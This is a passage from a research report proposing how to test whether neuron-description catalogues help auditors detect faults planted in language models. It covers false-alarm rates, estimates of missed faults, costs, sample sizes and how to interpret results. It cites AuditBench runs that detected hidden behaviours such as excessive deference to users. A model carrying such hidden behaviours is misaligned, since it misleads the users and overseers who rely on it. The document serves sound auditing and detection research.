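An auditor who can test neurons freely may still notice that the neurons' descriptions are wrong. The organisers could let all groups see which neurons respond to a passage, but stop them from running passages of their own choice just to check the descriptions. They should also ask auditors at the end which group they thought they were in. If most of the third group guessed correctly, those auditors may have stopped using the catalogue, and the comparison would be weaker evidence about its content.

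### Counting false alarms, misses and costs

Every group should also audit models with no planted fault. The organisers should finetune these models on harmless data, so that groups can't identify the faulty models just by detecting finetuning. This version of the step is also this report's own proposal.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a fault. Auditors with descriptions find 50% of the faults but wrongly report a fault in 10% of the sound models. Auditors without descriptions find 30% of the faults and wrongly report a fault in 2% of the sound models.

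| Auditors | Faults found | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With descriptions | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| Without descriptions | 15 | 19 | 44% |

The first group finds more faults, but a developer who acted on its reports would usually be investigating a sound model. If a group raises no false alarms in 60 audits of sound models, its false-alarm rate is probably below 5%.

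The organisers know which faults they planted, so they can count the misses directly and should report them by type. In *AuditBench*, an auditor limited to ordinary conversation found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read the results of a set of automatic tests, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. An average success rate would hide that these methods tend to miss different faults.

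Nobody knows how many faults a released model has, but two teams working separately can give a rough estimate, as biologists do when they count fish. If one team confirms 12 faults and the other 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the two teams have found 16, so about four remain. This report also proposes using this method in audits. The method assumes that the teams' successes are independent. If both teams rely on the same incomplete catalogue, the true number of misses will be higher than estimated.

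The last measure is the cost of each confirmed finding, counting everything needed to produce the descriptions. A catalogue that costs $21,000, like Transluce's, is a fixed cost, so its value depends on how many audits use it. With success rates of 30% without descriptions and 50% with them, a catalogue of price $C$ pays for itself after

$$n = 1.5 \times \frac{C}{c}$$

audits, where $c$ is the cost of one audit. That comes to 1,575 audits if an agent does each for $20, but only 16 if people do each for $2,000. Cheap agents therefore make descriptions harder to justify on cost, unless the descriptions find faults that repeated attempts never would.

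### How many audits the test needs

The number of audits depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. To detect a rise in success from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

audits, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 30% to 50%, the average is 0.4 and the formula gives

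$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.693 + 0.84 \times 0.678)^2}{0.04} \approx 93$$

or 279 audits for the three groups. The 2025 auditing game had four teams in all.

Descriptions should get credit only if the real ones beat both no descriptions and shuffled ones. To have at least an 80% chance that both comparisons succeed, each needs a 90% chance, which raises the number of audits to about 124 per group. If shuffled descriptions give some benefit, the test requires many more audits, since distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 388 per group.

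These figures assume independent audits. Lukassen and colleagues point out that repeated judgements of the same case are not independent, and use a statistical model that accounts for this. The simplest solution is to use a different faulty model for each of the 93 audits in a group. If a team instead audited 12 models eight times each, and results on the same model had a correlation of 0.3, the 96 audits would provide only about as much information as 31 independent ones. Giving all three groups the same models recovers some of the lost precision, because a difficult fault then makes the task harder for every group.

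AI agents could run the audits at a manageable cost. At $20 each, 279 audits of faulty models and 180 of sound ones would cost $9,180, less than half the price of Transluce's catalogue. Training the faulty models would cost extra, but Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small ones for their study.

### Reading the possible results

The organisers should agree in advance on what each result would mean. The table assumes equal rates of false alarms and enough audits to trust the differences.

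| No descriptions | Shuffled | Real | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50% | Correct descriptions help auditors find faults |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | The text helps, but matching it to the right neurons adds nothing |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | Some of the benefit comes from the text and some from its accuracy |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | Auditors trust the descriptions, but the real ones add nothing overall |
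| 30% | 30% | 30% | The descriptions have no large effect |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | The catalogue distracts auditors, whether or not it is correct |

The result in the second row would be the most damaging for catalogues, because without the shuffled group it would look like a clear success. The auditors would have found real faults without learning anything from the neurons. A company could still sensibly give its auditors a list of things to check, but it could write one at almost no cost and use it on every model.

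In a similar case involving features, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had been through a common kind of finetuning. When the researchers replaced the trained SAE with 32,768 random directions, the method still detected the finetuning. The finding about the model held, but it didn't depend on the trained features. The researchers tried only one set of random directions, so they are cautious about generalizing the result.

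The fourth row shows why the test needs a group with no catalogue. Real descriptions would beat shuffled ones by 15 points, but only because the shuffled ones misled people.

With 93 audits per group and success rates of 30%, the margin of error on a difference is about 13 points either way, so equal scores (the fifth row) would not rule out a modest benefit. Showing that two groups with success rates near 50% differ by less than 10 points takes about 430 audits per group.

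### What existing studies already provide

No study listed here meets every step, but several come close on one or two.

| Step | Closest study | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the auditor doesn't know | Sheshadri and colleagues | Plant faults that are not on a public list |
| Predictions made before the result is known | Karvonen and colleagues | Have auditors write their own predictions |
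| Equal budgets | Zhong and colleagues | Match total cost as well as the number of examples |
| Shuffled descriptions | None known for neurons in an audit | Run the third group |
| Models with no fault | Karvonen and colleagues, who mix false claims with true ones | Audit whole models that are sound |
| A measure of misses | Sheshadri and colleagues | Estimate misses in released models too |
| Cost per confirmed finding | Karvonen and colleagues, who put an investigation at $1–2 | Divide the full cost by the number of confirmed faults |

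The three studies in the table tested features and other internal tools, not neuron descriptions. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to look for hidden behaviours, so the quickest way to run the full test may be to repeat their audit on models like those in *AuditBench*. That would require a catalogue for either Llama 3.3 70B or the smaller Qwen 3 14B, the two open models on which *AuditBench* is based. A few lines of code could then shuffle the catalogue.
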